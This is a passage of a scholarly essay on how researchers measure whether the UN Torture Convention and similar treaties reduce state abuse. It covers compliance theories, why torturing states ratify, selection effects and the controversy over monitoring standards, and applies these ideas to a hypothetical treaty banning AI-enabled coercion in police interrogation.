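Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes start from the assumption that states are inclined to comply. Reopening every decision takes a lot of effort, so a ministry that has a rule normally follows it, and an official who wants to break a treaty has to win over colleagues. When states fall short, the Chayeses usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer,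 only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help.

Some torture may have similar causes. Police who have no forensic laboratory and face judges who expect a confession may beat suspects because they know no other way to close a case. A laboratory and some training would lower B. If B fell from 10 to 4, the government in the example would stop coercing even at the original expected cost of 5.

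Unclear wording is a problem for AI-enabled coercion too, because lawyers can honestly disagree about whether a stress monitor or a P300 test violates the Torture Convention. But officials can also exploit unclear wording. A lack of money or legal skill does not explain why the US Justice Department adopted its narrow reading of "intent" in 2002.

The Chayeses wrote mainly about security, economic and environmental treaties, and they concede that some states joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them. They regard human rights as an extreme case of delay, in which a treaty starts a process that may take a very long time. They also credit these treaties with helping cause the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Delay is a weaker explanation now than it was in 1993, because the Torture Convention has been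 in force for 39 years. If a state joined early and still tortures, delay is probably not the only reason.

### Enforcement and shallow promises

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but doubt that much can be learned from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the orchestras in her district, which now rehearse 75 per cent less. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

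Governments tend to choose treaties they can easily keep. Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States will keep a shallow treaty even with little or no enforcement, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised very little. For example, SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent.

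A ban on AI-enabled coercion could easily be shallow. If it covered only interrogations that a machine conducts with no human present, nearly every member would comply from the first day, because the products companies now sell to police mostly assist human interrogators.

Treaties that require larger changes in behaviour need stronger punishment for cheating. Downs and colleagues model two states that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent, agree to cut them, and punish cheating by raising them again. If the agreed cut is 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to prevent cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

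They also describe a real case involving oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, legal limits on the oil that tankers could deliberately discharge at sea had little success. Governments then negotiated a rule that tankers must have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. In the decision rule, d rose because an inspector can find a missing tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and detention raised s and C.

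Torture is much harder to punish in this way. A port loses little by detaining a tanker, but a foreign government might have to give up trade or a military base to punish conduct that does it no harm. The orchestra analogy also fits the Torture Convention badly. The convention requires a state whose police torture routinely to change its behavior a great deal, yet enforcement is weak. Downs and colleagues would expect states to avoid promises they will keep breaking, but many torturing states joined.

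The two camps also disagree about whether exposure alone deters violators. Downs and colleagues quote the Chayeses as arguing that a high chance of discovery does so even if no sanctions follow. The decision rule gives this little support. If s is zero, the expected cost is zero however high d is. If s is 0.1, even certain detection would raise the expected cost in the example only to 10, which equals the benefit.

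The Chayeses' reason was that discovery reduces the benefit of the violation itself. That may well be true of a coerced confession, because a judge who learns how the police obtained it can throw it out. But torture meant to frighten a whole neighbourhood works only if the neighbours know about it.

### The opinion of other governments

Damage to a government's reputation could be a penalty that nobody has to organise. If a government breaks one promise, others may be less willing to trust its next one. Downs and Jones (2002) called reputation the linchpin of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. The lost trust is part of C in the decision rule. Hathaway thinks that if states weigh only what they gain and lose, reputation is the main reason left for them to honour a human rights promise that is burdensome to keep.

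Simmons explains why concern for reputation is often a weak reason to comply. Other governments can judge only what they can observe, and interrogators work in secret. Those governments must also care enough to act on what they learn. A government can have several reputations at once, so one that tortures detainees but repays its debts may appal human rights lawyers and still borrow at low interest rates. Hathaway adds that where monitoring is weak, governments are rewarded for the positions they take rather than for what they do, so ratifying a treaty might improve the reputation of a government that tortures.

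Governments may also conform without calculating how a bad reputation would hurt them. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, both law professors, call this process acculturation and treated it as a distinct influence on states in *How to Influence States* (2004). In *Socializing States*, they distinguish it from material inducement (rewards and penalties) and from persuasion. An interior minister whom nobody has paid or persuaded may still copy what respected governments do because he wants his own government to be one of them.

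But he may copy only what other governments can see. Goodman and Jinks address this objection themselves in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008). Some of the evidence for acculturation also shows "decoupling", in which states make formal commitments that they do not follow in practice, and critics worry that acculturation makes this gap permanent. A ministry could publish a code of AI ethics modelled on its neighbours' while its police kept using the stress monitor. Acculturation therefore seems better at explaining why governments ratify treaties than at explaining how their police behave.

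### Pressure from inside the country

Simmons thinks that human rights treaties work through the domestic politics of the countries that ratify them, and that scholars have been looking for their effects elsewhere. In her account, a treaty can put a reform on the national agenda when the government would not have proposed it. It also gives lawyers and judges a rule to use, and can encourage people to organise.

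A mother whose son came home from the police station with broken ribs can plead for mercy whether or not her government has ratified a treaty against such abuse. If it has, she can also hold it to an explicit public promise, and in some countries her lawyer can rely on that promise in court.

Whether people organise to demand a right depends on how much they value it and how likely they are to win it. In a stable democracy, most people already enjoy the right not to be tortured, so they have little to gain by campaigning for it. In a stable autocracy, they may want it badly but have almost no chance of success. Simmons therefore expects treaties to help most in the many countries that are neither, and her statistics support this. *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023) similarly argues that rights improve where people have a reason and a way to demand them, and that ratified treaties help.

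Protests and lawsuits mainly raise s, and a treaty that no foreign government enforces might still raise it from 0.1 to 0.3 through them. Judges can also lower B by refusing to admit forced confessions.

But people who benefit from coercion can organise too. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) discusses a working paper in which the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin makes this objection. Drawing attention to an abuse may lead its defenders to try harder. Suppose campaigners raise s to 0.3, and the police respond by keeping lawyers out of the stations, so that d falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The expected cost is then 4.5, slightly less than before the treaty.

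Even so, domestic pressure is probably the most promising of these explanations of how a treaty could reduce torture, because it relies on the people with the most to lose from torture rather than on foreign governments. This pressure is weakest where the state can find and arrest the organisers, which AI surveillance may make easier.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that every government would torture if the benefit were large enough, but some officials would never consider it. The Chayeses quote Jon Elster, a leading theorist of rational choice, who came to believe that social norms motivate people in ways that no theory of rational calculation can explain.

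A treaty may help to create such a norm. Hathaway summarises a theory by the legal scholar Harold Koh in which officials, activists and others argue over particular cases until a rule emerges, and after enough repetition officials come to accept the rule as their own. A ban on AI-enabled coercion would start with a weaker norm behind it, because many people learn early that it is shameful to beat a prisoner, but hardly anyone learns the same about reading a prisoner's pulse through a camera.

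The rule also overlooks that officials within a government have different incentives. A detective may earn a promotion for a confession obtained by torture, while a diplomat has to explain the torture to a UN committee. A penalty that harms the state may never affect the detective, who could go on torturing even after the minister has told him to stop. Disobedience can also protect detainees. An officer who refuses an order to torture can cite his government's promise never to give such an order.

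Finally, leaders act on their own estimate of the odds, which can be wrong. Simmons gives the example of Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile, whose government ratified the Torture Convention. He did not expect later governments to use it to hold him to account a generation later. Even if he had, such a distant penalty might not have deterred him. If a leader gives a penalty twenty years away only 40 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, C falls from 100 to 40. With s at 0.3, the expected penalty is then 6, and the leader keeps coercing.

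Leaders can also overestimate the risk. A leader who does might stop torturing even though no court would have tried him, but he would probably become less afraid as he watched other torturers go unpunished.

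## Why do states that torture ratify treaties against torture?

Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey had all ratified the Torture Convention when Hathaway (2003) named them as countries with documented records of horrific abuse. She reported that, on average, torture was about as common in countries that had ratified as in those that had not. If governments ratified only when they meant to comply, the countries that ratified should have had much better records.

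Hathaway's main study, published a year earlier, covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five areas of human rights law. For torture, she used the US State Department's annual reports to score each country on a five-point scale. She then compared ratifiers with non-ratifiers, allowing for other influences on abuse, such as war and type of government. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice. In some comparisons, ratifiers did worse than their other characteristics would have predicted.

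Hathaway suspected that the credit a government gets for joining a treaty could sometimes make abuse easier. The government can point to it when diplomats or its own citizens complain, and as pressure for reform fades, the government might even torture more.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied killings, torture, disappearances and long detention without charge between 1976 and 1999. Over those years the average state ratified a growing share of the main human rights treaties, while the share of states with repressive records also grew. They concluded that governments often ratified for show and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. But they also found that international campaign groups improved how governments behaved. They called this the "paradox of empty promises", because a government may ratify a treaty without intending to comply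 and still give campaigners a commitment to hold it to.

Their examples are less convincing than their statistics. Guatemala had ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. But Guatemala was in a civil war until 1996, which probably explains more of the violence than the treaties do. Iraq had ratified every one of the six except the Torture Convention by 1994, when Amnesty International described its repression as extreme.

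Neumayer (2005), in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*, found that respect for human rights was more likely to improve with ratification in countries that were more democratic or whose citizens took part in more international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification made no difference or was associated with more abuse.

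Goodman and Jinks had already criticised Hathaway's study in 2003, and some of their objections apply to the later work too. They doubted that a treaty's effect begins on the day a state ratifies. Suppose a government plans to ratify in 2005 and prepares by retraining its police in 2003, which cuts torture from 1,000 cases a year to 600. A researcher who compares 2004 with 2006 finds 600 cases in both years and concludes that the treaty did nothing. They also questioned whether ratifying could protect an abusive government from criticism, since a government that nobody is watching has little need of protection, and one that people are watching closely can hardly gain respect from a promise it is visibly breaking. Stricter monitoring after ratification could also make a country's record look worse.

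### How a useless treaty can look helpful or harmful

The figures could also mislead because states choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, a treaty has no effect on anyone. Police abuse 10 per cent of detainees in the 50 states with strong courts and 60 per cent in the 50 with weak courts.

Suppose 80 per cent of the states with strong courts ratify, and 40 per cent of those with weak courts do. The ratifiers are then 40 states with strong courts and 20 with weak ones, and their average abuse rate is (40 × 10 + 20 × 60) ÷ 60, or 26.7 per cent. The non-ratifiers average 47.5 per cent, so the treaty seems to have cut abuse by almost half.

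If the ratification rates are the other way round, the same useless treaty seems to do great harm:

| Who joins more often | Ratifiers | Their average abuse rate | Non-ratifiers | Their average abuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with strong courts | 40 strong, 20 weak | 26.7% | 10 strong, 30 weak | 47.5% |
| States with weak courts | 20 strong, 40 weak | 43.3% | 30 strong, 10 weak | 22.5% |

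Ratification doesn't change how any police officer behaves in these cases. The gaps are selection effects, meaning differences between ratifiers and non-ratifiers that come from which states choose to ratify. A researcher who knew that courts matter and could measure their strength could remove the error by comparing ratifiers and non-ratifiers with similar courts. States with strong courts have an abuse rate of 10 per cent whether they ratify or not, and states with weak courts have a rate of 60 per cent. But if the states instead differ in how badly each president wants to stay in power, no official statistic records that difference.

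There is some evidence for both rows of the table. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied which states joined the Torture Convention between 1985 and 1996. Among democracies, those that did not torture joined at the highest rates. Among dictatorships, the pattern was reversed. On one widely used measure, no dictatorships without torture ratified in those years, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent. At those rates, about a third of the occasional torturers and about half of the frequent ones would join within twelve years.

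The result depends somewhat on how torture is measured. Vreeland also used Hathaway's torture scores, which correlated only moderately with the other set (0.67). On her scale, the pattern was weaker among dictatorships with the worst scores, although they still joined more often than dictatorships with no reported torture.

Hathaway argued that dictatorships that torture risk very little by joining, since they have no independent courts to enforce the promise. Democracies that torture hesitate to join because they have more to fear from their own judges. This explains why a torturing dictator might not mind joining, but not why he would be more eager to join than a dictator who doesn't torture.

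### Sincere and mistaken joiners

Some governments ratify because they want the torture to stop. A new democracy may inherit police who have beaten suspects for decades, and its leaders may fear that the old rulers will return to power. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that insecure democracies join human rights treaties to "lock in" reforms that a later government might otherwise undo. The leaders of such a country may sincerely intend to comply even if its torture record is terrible when they ratify.

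Even a government that intends to comply can fail to stop torture, because torturers are often junior police officers and soldiers whom ministers do not fully control, as Neumayer points out.

Other governments misjudge the risk. Simmons thinks most governments ratify sincerely, and that the rest, which she calls "false positives", gamble that nobody will press them to comply. Pinochet's government in Chile looks like an example. But mistakes alone probably don't explain why the worst dictatorships ratify more often than milder ones, so several scholars have looked for a reason that would appeal to torturers in particular.

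### Opposition parties

Vreeland's answer starts with why some dictatorships torture more than others. Where one party, one junta or one man holds all the power, people are sure they will be punished if they defy the regime, so few do. The regime relies on the fear of torture but seldom needs to torture anyone. It also doesn't want to weaken that fear by making gestures against torture.

In a dictatorship that allows several parties, the existence of legal parties shows people that some criticism is safe, but nobody knows exactly how much. More people speak out, and the police torture those who go further than the ruler will tolerate. The parties also use what influence they have to press the government for concessions. The ruler joins the Torture Convention as one such concession because he gives up little by doing so.

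In Chile, Pinochet legalised political parties and signed the convention in 1987, then ratified it in 1988. If Vreeland is right, opposition parties make dictators more likely both to torture and to ratify, and neither causes the other. Weak courts were likewise associated with both abuse and ratification in the second row of the table.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, found a weak point in Vreeland's account. If the treaty does not constrain a dictator, it is unclear why his opponents would use their limited influence to push for it, and if it does, Vreeland needs to explain how. An opposition party could reply that even a small chance of a future trial is worth asking for, and in Chile that chance turned out to be real.

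They also dispute the statistics. Once Vreeland accounts for parties and other factors, the link between torture and joining is no longer statistically significant, but its estimated size hardly shrinks. Countries with opposition parties also tend to have more torture, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. On these data, Vreeland's explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Ratification as a threat

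Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that some dictators join the convention because they intend to break it and want their opponents to know.

Their argument holds only if the treaty makes torture at least a little riskier for a ruler. The convention requires members to prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer who is on their territory, so a dictator who joined, kept torturing and then lost power might have fewer safe places to go. A ruler who joins and tortures despite that risk shows how much he wants to keep power.

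Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Two dictators face similar opponents. The first expects to be killed if he loses power, so staying in power is worth 100 to him. The second could live comfortably abroad, so staying is worth only 20. Torture raises either man's chance of staying in power by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to the first dictator and 4 to the second. Once a ruler has joined the treaty, torture carries an expected penalty of 8. If joining also persuades his opponents that he will do anything to keep power, some of them decide not to act against him, and his chance of staying rises by another 10 percentage points.

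The first dictator gets 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 if he joins the treaty and keeps torturing, and 20 if he stays out, so he joins. The second gets 4 + 2 − 8 = −2 if he joins and keeps torturing, 2 if he joins and stops, and 4 if he stays out, so he stays out. An opposition that understands these incentives can tell the two apart by checking who joined.

If this is right, opponents of a ruler who joins should become less active, so he should torture somewhat less and stay in power longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this prediction on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 74 never signed the convention. Signatories were less likely to lose power in any given year than similar regimes that had not signed. They also faced less opposition activity and reduced their repression.

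Signatories' longer survival in office does not prove that anyone read the signature as a threat. Hollyer and Rosendorff accept that selection explains part of the difference, because the rulers most willing to fight for power would last longer with or without a treaty. A ruler might also sign because he already feels safe. The theory also requires the opposition to read a promise not to torture as a sign of readiness to torture, which is a lot to expect. And the danger of arrest abroad probably seemed remote to most dictators before British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, two years after these data end.

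Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, re-examined whether the autocrats who joined the convention were worse to begin with. They used only the years before each autocrat ratified and controlled for opposition parties, income and trade. Future members scored clearly worse on torture than autocrats who stayed out. They scored only slightly worse on a broader measure of political terror, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Hollyer and Rosendorff think joining had at best a small effect on how autocrats behaved afterwards, smaller than their earlier work suggested.

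Of their two examples, Chad fits the theory better than Uganda. Idriss Déby of Chad faced repeated coup attempts between 1990 and 1995, responded with large-scale torture, and joined the convention in 1995. He held power until his death in 2021. Uganda had a terrible record in the 1980s and joined in 1986, under Yoweri Museveni. But Museveni had seized power only that January, so the worst of the earlier abuse took place under the governments he fought against.

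### Rewards from abroad

Many scholars have assumed that governments ratify to please other governments. An abusive state might hope for more aid, an investment treaty or praise from Washington. Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, observed that this assumption recurred in the literature but that nobody had tested it.

Nielsen and Simmons tested whether states are rewarded for making four commitments: the Torture Convention, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and an optional addition to each that lets individuals complain to the treaty's expert committee. The optional additions should earn more credit because they are harder to ignore. Nielsen and Simmons looked for more foreign aid, more trade and investment agreements, and more public praise from the European Union, the United States and Amnesty International. They found almost no sign of any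 of these.

Donors have better ways of judging a government than checking whether it has ratified a treaty. When the US Congress barred economic aid to severe human rights violators in 1975, it commissioned detailed reports on what each government did rather than relying on ratification.

Nielsen and Simmons could not observe what leaders privately hoped for, but they argue that leaders would have noticed if the rewards never came and stopped expecting them. That seems right for a state that joined in 2005 and could look at twenty years of other countries' experience, but less so for one that joined in 1987. Some states may also have been rewarded even if the average state was not. For example, the EU's GSP+ scheme cuts tariffs for some poorer countries if they ratify a list of treaties that includes the Torture Convention. A government that wants those cuts has a material reason to ratify,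 whether or not it tortures prisoners.

Foreign rewards probably explain some ratifications but not the general pattern. Imitation of other governments, which Goodman and Jinks emphasise, may explain more of the pattern, but it gives states that torture no special reason to join. Vreeland's domestic theory and that of Hollyer and Rosendorff each offer such a reason. Both could be true, in different countries, but neither has decisive evidence.

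### Correcting for who joins

To measure a treaty's effect, researchers do not need to establish why each state joined, but they must keep those reasons from skewing the comparison. Political scientists debated how to do this in 2005, in a dispute about money rather than torture.

Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Simmons found that governments that accepted it imposed fewer restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments were mostly those already inclined to keep payments free. She estimated linked equations for whether a state accepts the commitment and whether it then restricts payments, which allowed for unmeasured influences on both decisions, such as political will. With that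 correction, most of the apparent treaty effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They objected that results like von Stein's depend heavily on assumptions about influences that nobody can observe. They preferred matching, which pairs each state that made the commitment with a similar state that did not and compares what the two do next. They still found that the commitment reduced restrictions. They also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, because a government may stay out precisely because it expects the rules to bind it.

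Each method has a serious weakness. Matching can account only for characteristics that someone has measured. Suppose two countries match on every measured characteristic, but the one that ratifies has a president who had already decided to reform the police. Matching would then attribute the effects of his decision to the treaty. Von Stein's method tries to account for unmeasured intentions like his, but it relies on an assumption about how much they affect the data.

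In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu tried to measure part of what was missing, which was states' general preferences about treaties. Lupu borrowed a technique that political scientists use to place legislators on a political spectrum. A senator who has backed nearly every environmental bill will probably back the next one, even if nobody knows why. Lupu treated joining a treaty like casting a vote, estimated each state's preferences from the many treaties it had or had not joined, and used those preferences to estimate how likely it was to join a particular treaty.

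Lupu could then match countries that had been about equally likely to join. Suppose two countries of similar wealth and type of government each had an estimated 60 per cent chance of joining the Torture Convention, and only one did. If torture later falls by the same amount in both, the treaty probably made no difference, but if it falls only in the country that joined, the treaty is a more believable explanation.

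Lupu used this approach to study three treaties. The convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but Lupu found no effect for the Torture Convention or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Lupu's method did find an effect for women's rights, so it doesn't wipe out every treaty effect. The treaties' effects may differ because some violations are easier to see than others. Anyone can read a law that stops a married woman from owning land, whereas a beating in a cell may have no witnesses except the people who carried it out. If so, a treaty's effect on AI-enabled coercion could depend on the form the coercion takes, since a published rule that blocks people's bank cards is easier to see than a stress monitor behind a locked door.

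But Lupu's result does not prove that the Torture Convention has no effect. A state's general willingness to join treaties differs from its willingness to stop torturing. A dictator who joins every treaty because he expects no consequences and a reformer who joins every treaty on principle could get the same score for willingness to join. If the convention reduced torture by the reformer's police and increased it by the dictator's, the average effect could be close to zero.

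The usual measures are also crude. Vreeland used a torture measure with only three levels (none, occasional and frequent), and Hollyer and Rosendorff used the same one. If a treaty cut a country's torture victims from 1,000 a year to 500, the country would probably count as a frequent torturer both before and after, so the measure would not show the improvement.

Even so, Lupu's finding is a better guide than the early comparisons. Hathaway's results and those of her first successors are weak evidence that ratification makes torture worse, because abusive dictatorships were more likely to ratify. They are also weak evidence that ratification greatly reduces it. The best estimate from the studies so far is an average effect near zero, though ratification may have reduced torture in some countries.

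### The first members of an AI ban

The same problem will arise as soon as states start joining a prohibition on AI-enabled coercion. It already affects the AI Framework Convention, which only the EU has ratified. The EU had banned several coercive uses of AI through its own AI Act more than a year before ratifying. If its governments avoid those uses in 2027, that will be very little evidence that the convention changed their behavior.

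Suppose that 30 states join a ban on AI stress monitors in interrogation, but only six of them have police who use the monitors. Two years later, one of those six has stopped. Officials could truthfully announce that 25 of the 30 members (83 per cent) comply. Suppose also that 12 states outside the treaty used the monitors at the start, and two of them have stopped. One in six users gave up the monitors both inside and outside the treaty, so there is no sign that the treaty had any effect. But with only six users among the members, one more or one fewer state stopping would change this result a great deal.

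A membership list full of abusive governments would be just as easy to misread. Opposition parties in semi-open autocracies may demand a ban because the police already use face recognition against their supporters. If rulers agree to the ban but keep using the technology, members will appear to use coercive AI more than non-members. This may only mean that the treaty attracted the countries where people were most worried, but critics would say it had failed or even made things worse.

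The terms a state accepts when it joins a treaty may reveal more than the fact that it joined. Vreeland notes that many more dictatorships were willing to ratify the Torture Convention than to accept its optional Articles 21 and 22, which let the expert committee hear complaints from other states and from individuals. If an AI ban had a similar option, a government that let outsiders examine its interrogation software would be taking a larger risk than one that only signed the main text. Accepting that risk would be a better sign of sincerity, although it would not show that the treaty had caused the government's good behaviour.

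In one respect, an AI ban might be easier to evaluate than the Torture Convention. Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, already forbids torture everywhere. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009) accepts that researchers cannot fully separate the effect of this rule from that of the convention. Comparing members with non-members therefore shows at most what the convention adds. No settled custom forbids a P300 test or a stress monitor as such, so the legal difference between members and non-members of an AI ban would be clearer.

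Researchers would still need to know what each state was doing before the treaty, and they could not learn that from company marketing. Someone would have to start counting installed systems and the interrogations that rely on them before the treaty opened for signature, and preferably before governments began preparing for it. Otherwise a state that quietly removed its monitors to join would look the same as one that never had any.

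## Can the data separate a treaty's effect from stricter monitoring and long trends?

Coders score a country for torture by reading what Amnesty International and the US State Department wrote about it that year. In the widely used Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) data, a country gets 0 if torture was frequent, 1 if there was some, and 2 if there was none. Where the two reports differ, coders follow Amnesty's.

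These numbers measure only reported torture, which is less than the torture that took place. That would matter little for judging a treaty if the reported share stayed the same. If monitors always learned of one case in ten, a fall from 1,000 cases to 500 would appear as a fall from 100 reported cases to 50. But if monitors improved in the meantime and learned of one case in five, they would report 100 cases both times, and the treaty would seem to have done nothing.

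Average repression scores worldwide hardly moved in 35 years, although democracy spread and human rights groups multiplied. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, the political scientist Fariss (2014) argues that conduct improved while monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. He calls this shift in monitoring the changing standard of accountability.

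The State Department's reports on Guatemala show how much the source material changed:

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole report, in words | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| Length of the part on torture, in words | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| CIRI torture score | 0 (frequent) | 1 (some) | 0 (frequent) |

Guatemala got the same score in 1981, during a civil war, as it did in 2001, when it was at peace. Its score was worse in 2001 than in 1991. Torture may have increased over that decade, or the State Department may have known more, since it wrote more than six times as much about it.

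Amnesty's coverage also changed. Guatemalan agents were already making opponents disappear in the 1960s, but Amnesty did not document the practice there until 1976 because it had concentrated on political prisoners. Courts also became stricter. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future call some acts torture that it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. These could well include the hooding and sleep deprivation in *Ireland v. United Kingdom*. Monitors do not revise their old reports, so the early scores still reflect the early standard.

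### A correction based on killings

To correct for this, Fariss needed records based on a constant standard. He used five datasets that list the years in which governments carried out genocides, other mass killings or political executions. Massacres are harder to hide than beatings. Scholars also revise these lists when a truth commission or a historian finds new evidence, so they can judge a massacre in 1965 by the same standard as one in 2005.

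His statistical method comes from educational testing. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's ability directly, but can estimate it from the pupil's answers to questions of varying difficulty. Fariss treats a country's respect for people's physical safety as the hidden ability, θ, and treats each torture score or list of killings as a question. For a scale such as CIRI's, the chance that a country gets the worst score in year t is

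P(worst score) = F(αₜ − βθ)

F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. β is how closely the scale follows the hidden quality, and αₜ is how strict the reports are in year t. Earlier models used the same α every year. Fariss lets it vary by year for the eight scales based on annual reports, but keeps it constant for the five lists of killings.

Suppose θ is 0, β is 1, and α rises from −1 to 0.5 over twenty years. The chance of the worst score then rises from 27 to 62 per cent, although the police behave as before.

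Fariss applied the model to the years from 1949 to 2010 and found that respect for physical safety worsened until some point in the 1970s, then improved. When he held the standard, α, constant, the same data showed no such improvement. The model with a changing standard also fitted the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It scored 53,706, compared with 55,027 for the constant model, on a measure where lower is better and a gap of ten is already substantial.

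Fariss found no change in the reports' standard for political imprisonment, which makes sense because that was Amnesty's original cause. If the model automatically turned every flat score into a stricter standard, it should have done so for political imprisonment too.

Fariss then compared states that had ratified the Torture Convention with states that had not, allowing for democracy, income, population and each country's record the year before. Ratification was associated with slightly more repression when he used the uncorrected scores, as in the early studies, and slightly less when he used the corrected ones. The evidence for the link with less repression is weak, since chance alone would produce a link at least as strong nearly 10 per cent of the time. The evidence that the correction changed the result is much stronger (p < 0.004). Fariss also writes that the comparison was not designed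 to establish causes, and that governments with better records may simply have been more likely to ratify.

### Whether fewer massacres mean less torture

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli, who helped to create the CIRI scores, and Mikhail Filippov tested the correction by replacing all the scores for torture, political imprisonment and other lesser violations with random numbers and running Fariss's model again. They got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed his assumptions and let every indicator have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

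The flexible α probably explains the first result. When torture scores change worldwide from one year to the next, the model can attribute a worsening to stricter reports and an improvement to more lenient ones. Torture scores can still help rank countries within a year, but the worldwide trend has to come from the lists with a fixed α, which cover only killings.

If a government shot hundreds of prisoners in 1982 and none in 2002, but beat as many prisoners in 2002 as in 1982, its corrected score would rise. The end of the shootings would be a great improvement, but the higher score would not show that the police had stopped torturing prisoners.

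Fariss replied that the critique contained many factual errors and gave little evidence that human rights were not improving or that the standard had stayed the same. In 2014, he had also tried versions of the model without one of its stronger assumptions, that different kinds of abuse in the same country and year are related only through the overall level of repression. Those versions still showed an improvement, but they do not address the random-number test.

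Fariss makes a good case that the reports grew stricter, so flat scores are poor evidence that torture stayed as common as before. His critics make an equally good case that his upward trend depends on the decline of mass killing. Torture may well have become rarer since the 1970s, but we cannot establish that from these scores.

### Improvement that began before the treaty

Even if repression declined, researchers may credit a treaty with a decline that was already under way. Chilton and Posner think this explains many of the favourable findings (*Treaties and Human Rights*, 2018). Both are law professors at the University of Chicago, and Posner is one of the two sceptics Simmons quotes.

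A country usually ratifies a treaty once and almost never withdraws, so its years in the treaty come after its years outside it. Anything that improves gradually will therefore look better under the treaty. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people in 1980 and 20 fewer each year after that. The country ratifies in 1990, and the treaty changes nothing. The police torture an average of 910 people a year in the 1980s and 710 in the 1990s, so someone who simply compared the two decades would conclude that the treaty spared 200 people a year.

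Chilton and Posner plotted countries' scores for the ten years before and after they ratified. On Fariss's measure, repression was already declining before states ratified the Torture Convention or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the decline did not visibly speed up afterwards. Countries' scores in 1980, before the Torture Convention existed, accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their scores in 2000.

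Goodman and Jinks had warned that governments may reform in preparation for ratifying, in which case the treaty would have caused some of the early improvement. Such preparation could explain a few years of progress before ratification, but it cannot easily explain an improvement that began in the 1970s, because the General Assembly did not adopt the Torture Convention until 1984.

Chilton and Posner acknowledge that the graphs don't control for other influences, such as war or economic growth, and that they end ten years after ratification. Chile ratified the treaty in 1988 and British police arrested Pinochet in 1998, so a ten-year graph would have ended just as the treaty became a serious danger to him.

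### Thirty-five attempts to find an effect

Chilton and Posner then looked for effects of three treaties: the Torture Convention, the Covenant, and the convention on discrimination against women. They tested the treaties against suitable measures, in seven pairs. For example, they tested the Torture Convention once against the CIRI torture score and once against Fariss's scores.

In a simple comparison of years with and without ratification, five of the seven pairs showed a statistically significant improvement, but the Torture Convention was associated with worse CIRI torture scores. Four pairs still showed an improvement after adjustment for income, population and democracy. Neither comparison accounted for long trends, so the study also used five methods that do, making 35 tests in all.

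| Method | What it compares | Significant improvements (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous score | A country's score with what its score the year before would predict | 3 |
| Fixed effects | Each country with itself, after removing changes common to all countries | 1 |
| Fixed effects with national trends | Each country with a continuation of its own steady trend | 1 |
| Yearly changes | The change in score just after ratification with changes in other years | 0 |
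| Delayed effects | Scores before ratification with the combined effect over several years after it | 0 |

Fixed effects are the standard tool in this field. Suppose country A ratifies a treaty and country B does not. The share of detainees whom the police abuse falls from 50 to 40 per cent in A, and from 20 to 12 per cent in B. Comparing the final rates makes the treaty look harmful, because A's rate is still much higher. Fixed effects remove the lasting difference between the two countries, which may come from B's better courts. They also subtract the 8-point fall that occurred in B without the treaty from the 10-point fall in A, so the treaty's estimated effect is a 2-point reduction in abuse.

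Even those 2 points may overstate the treaty's effect if A was improving faster than B for other reasons. Including a separate trend for each country corrects for this, as long as A's improvement was steady.

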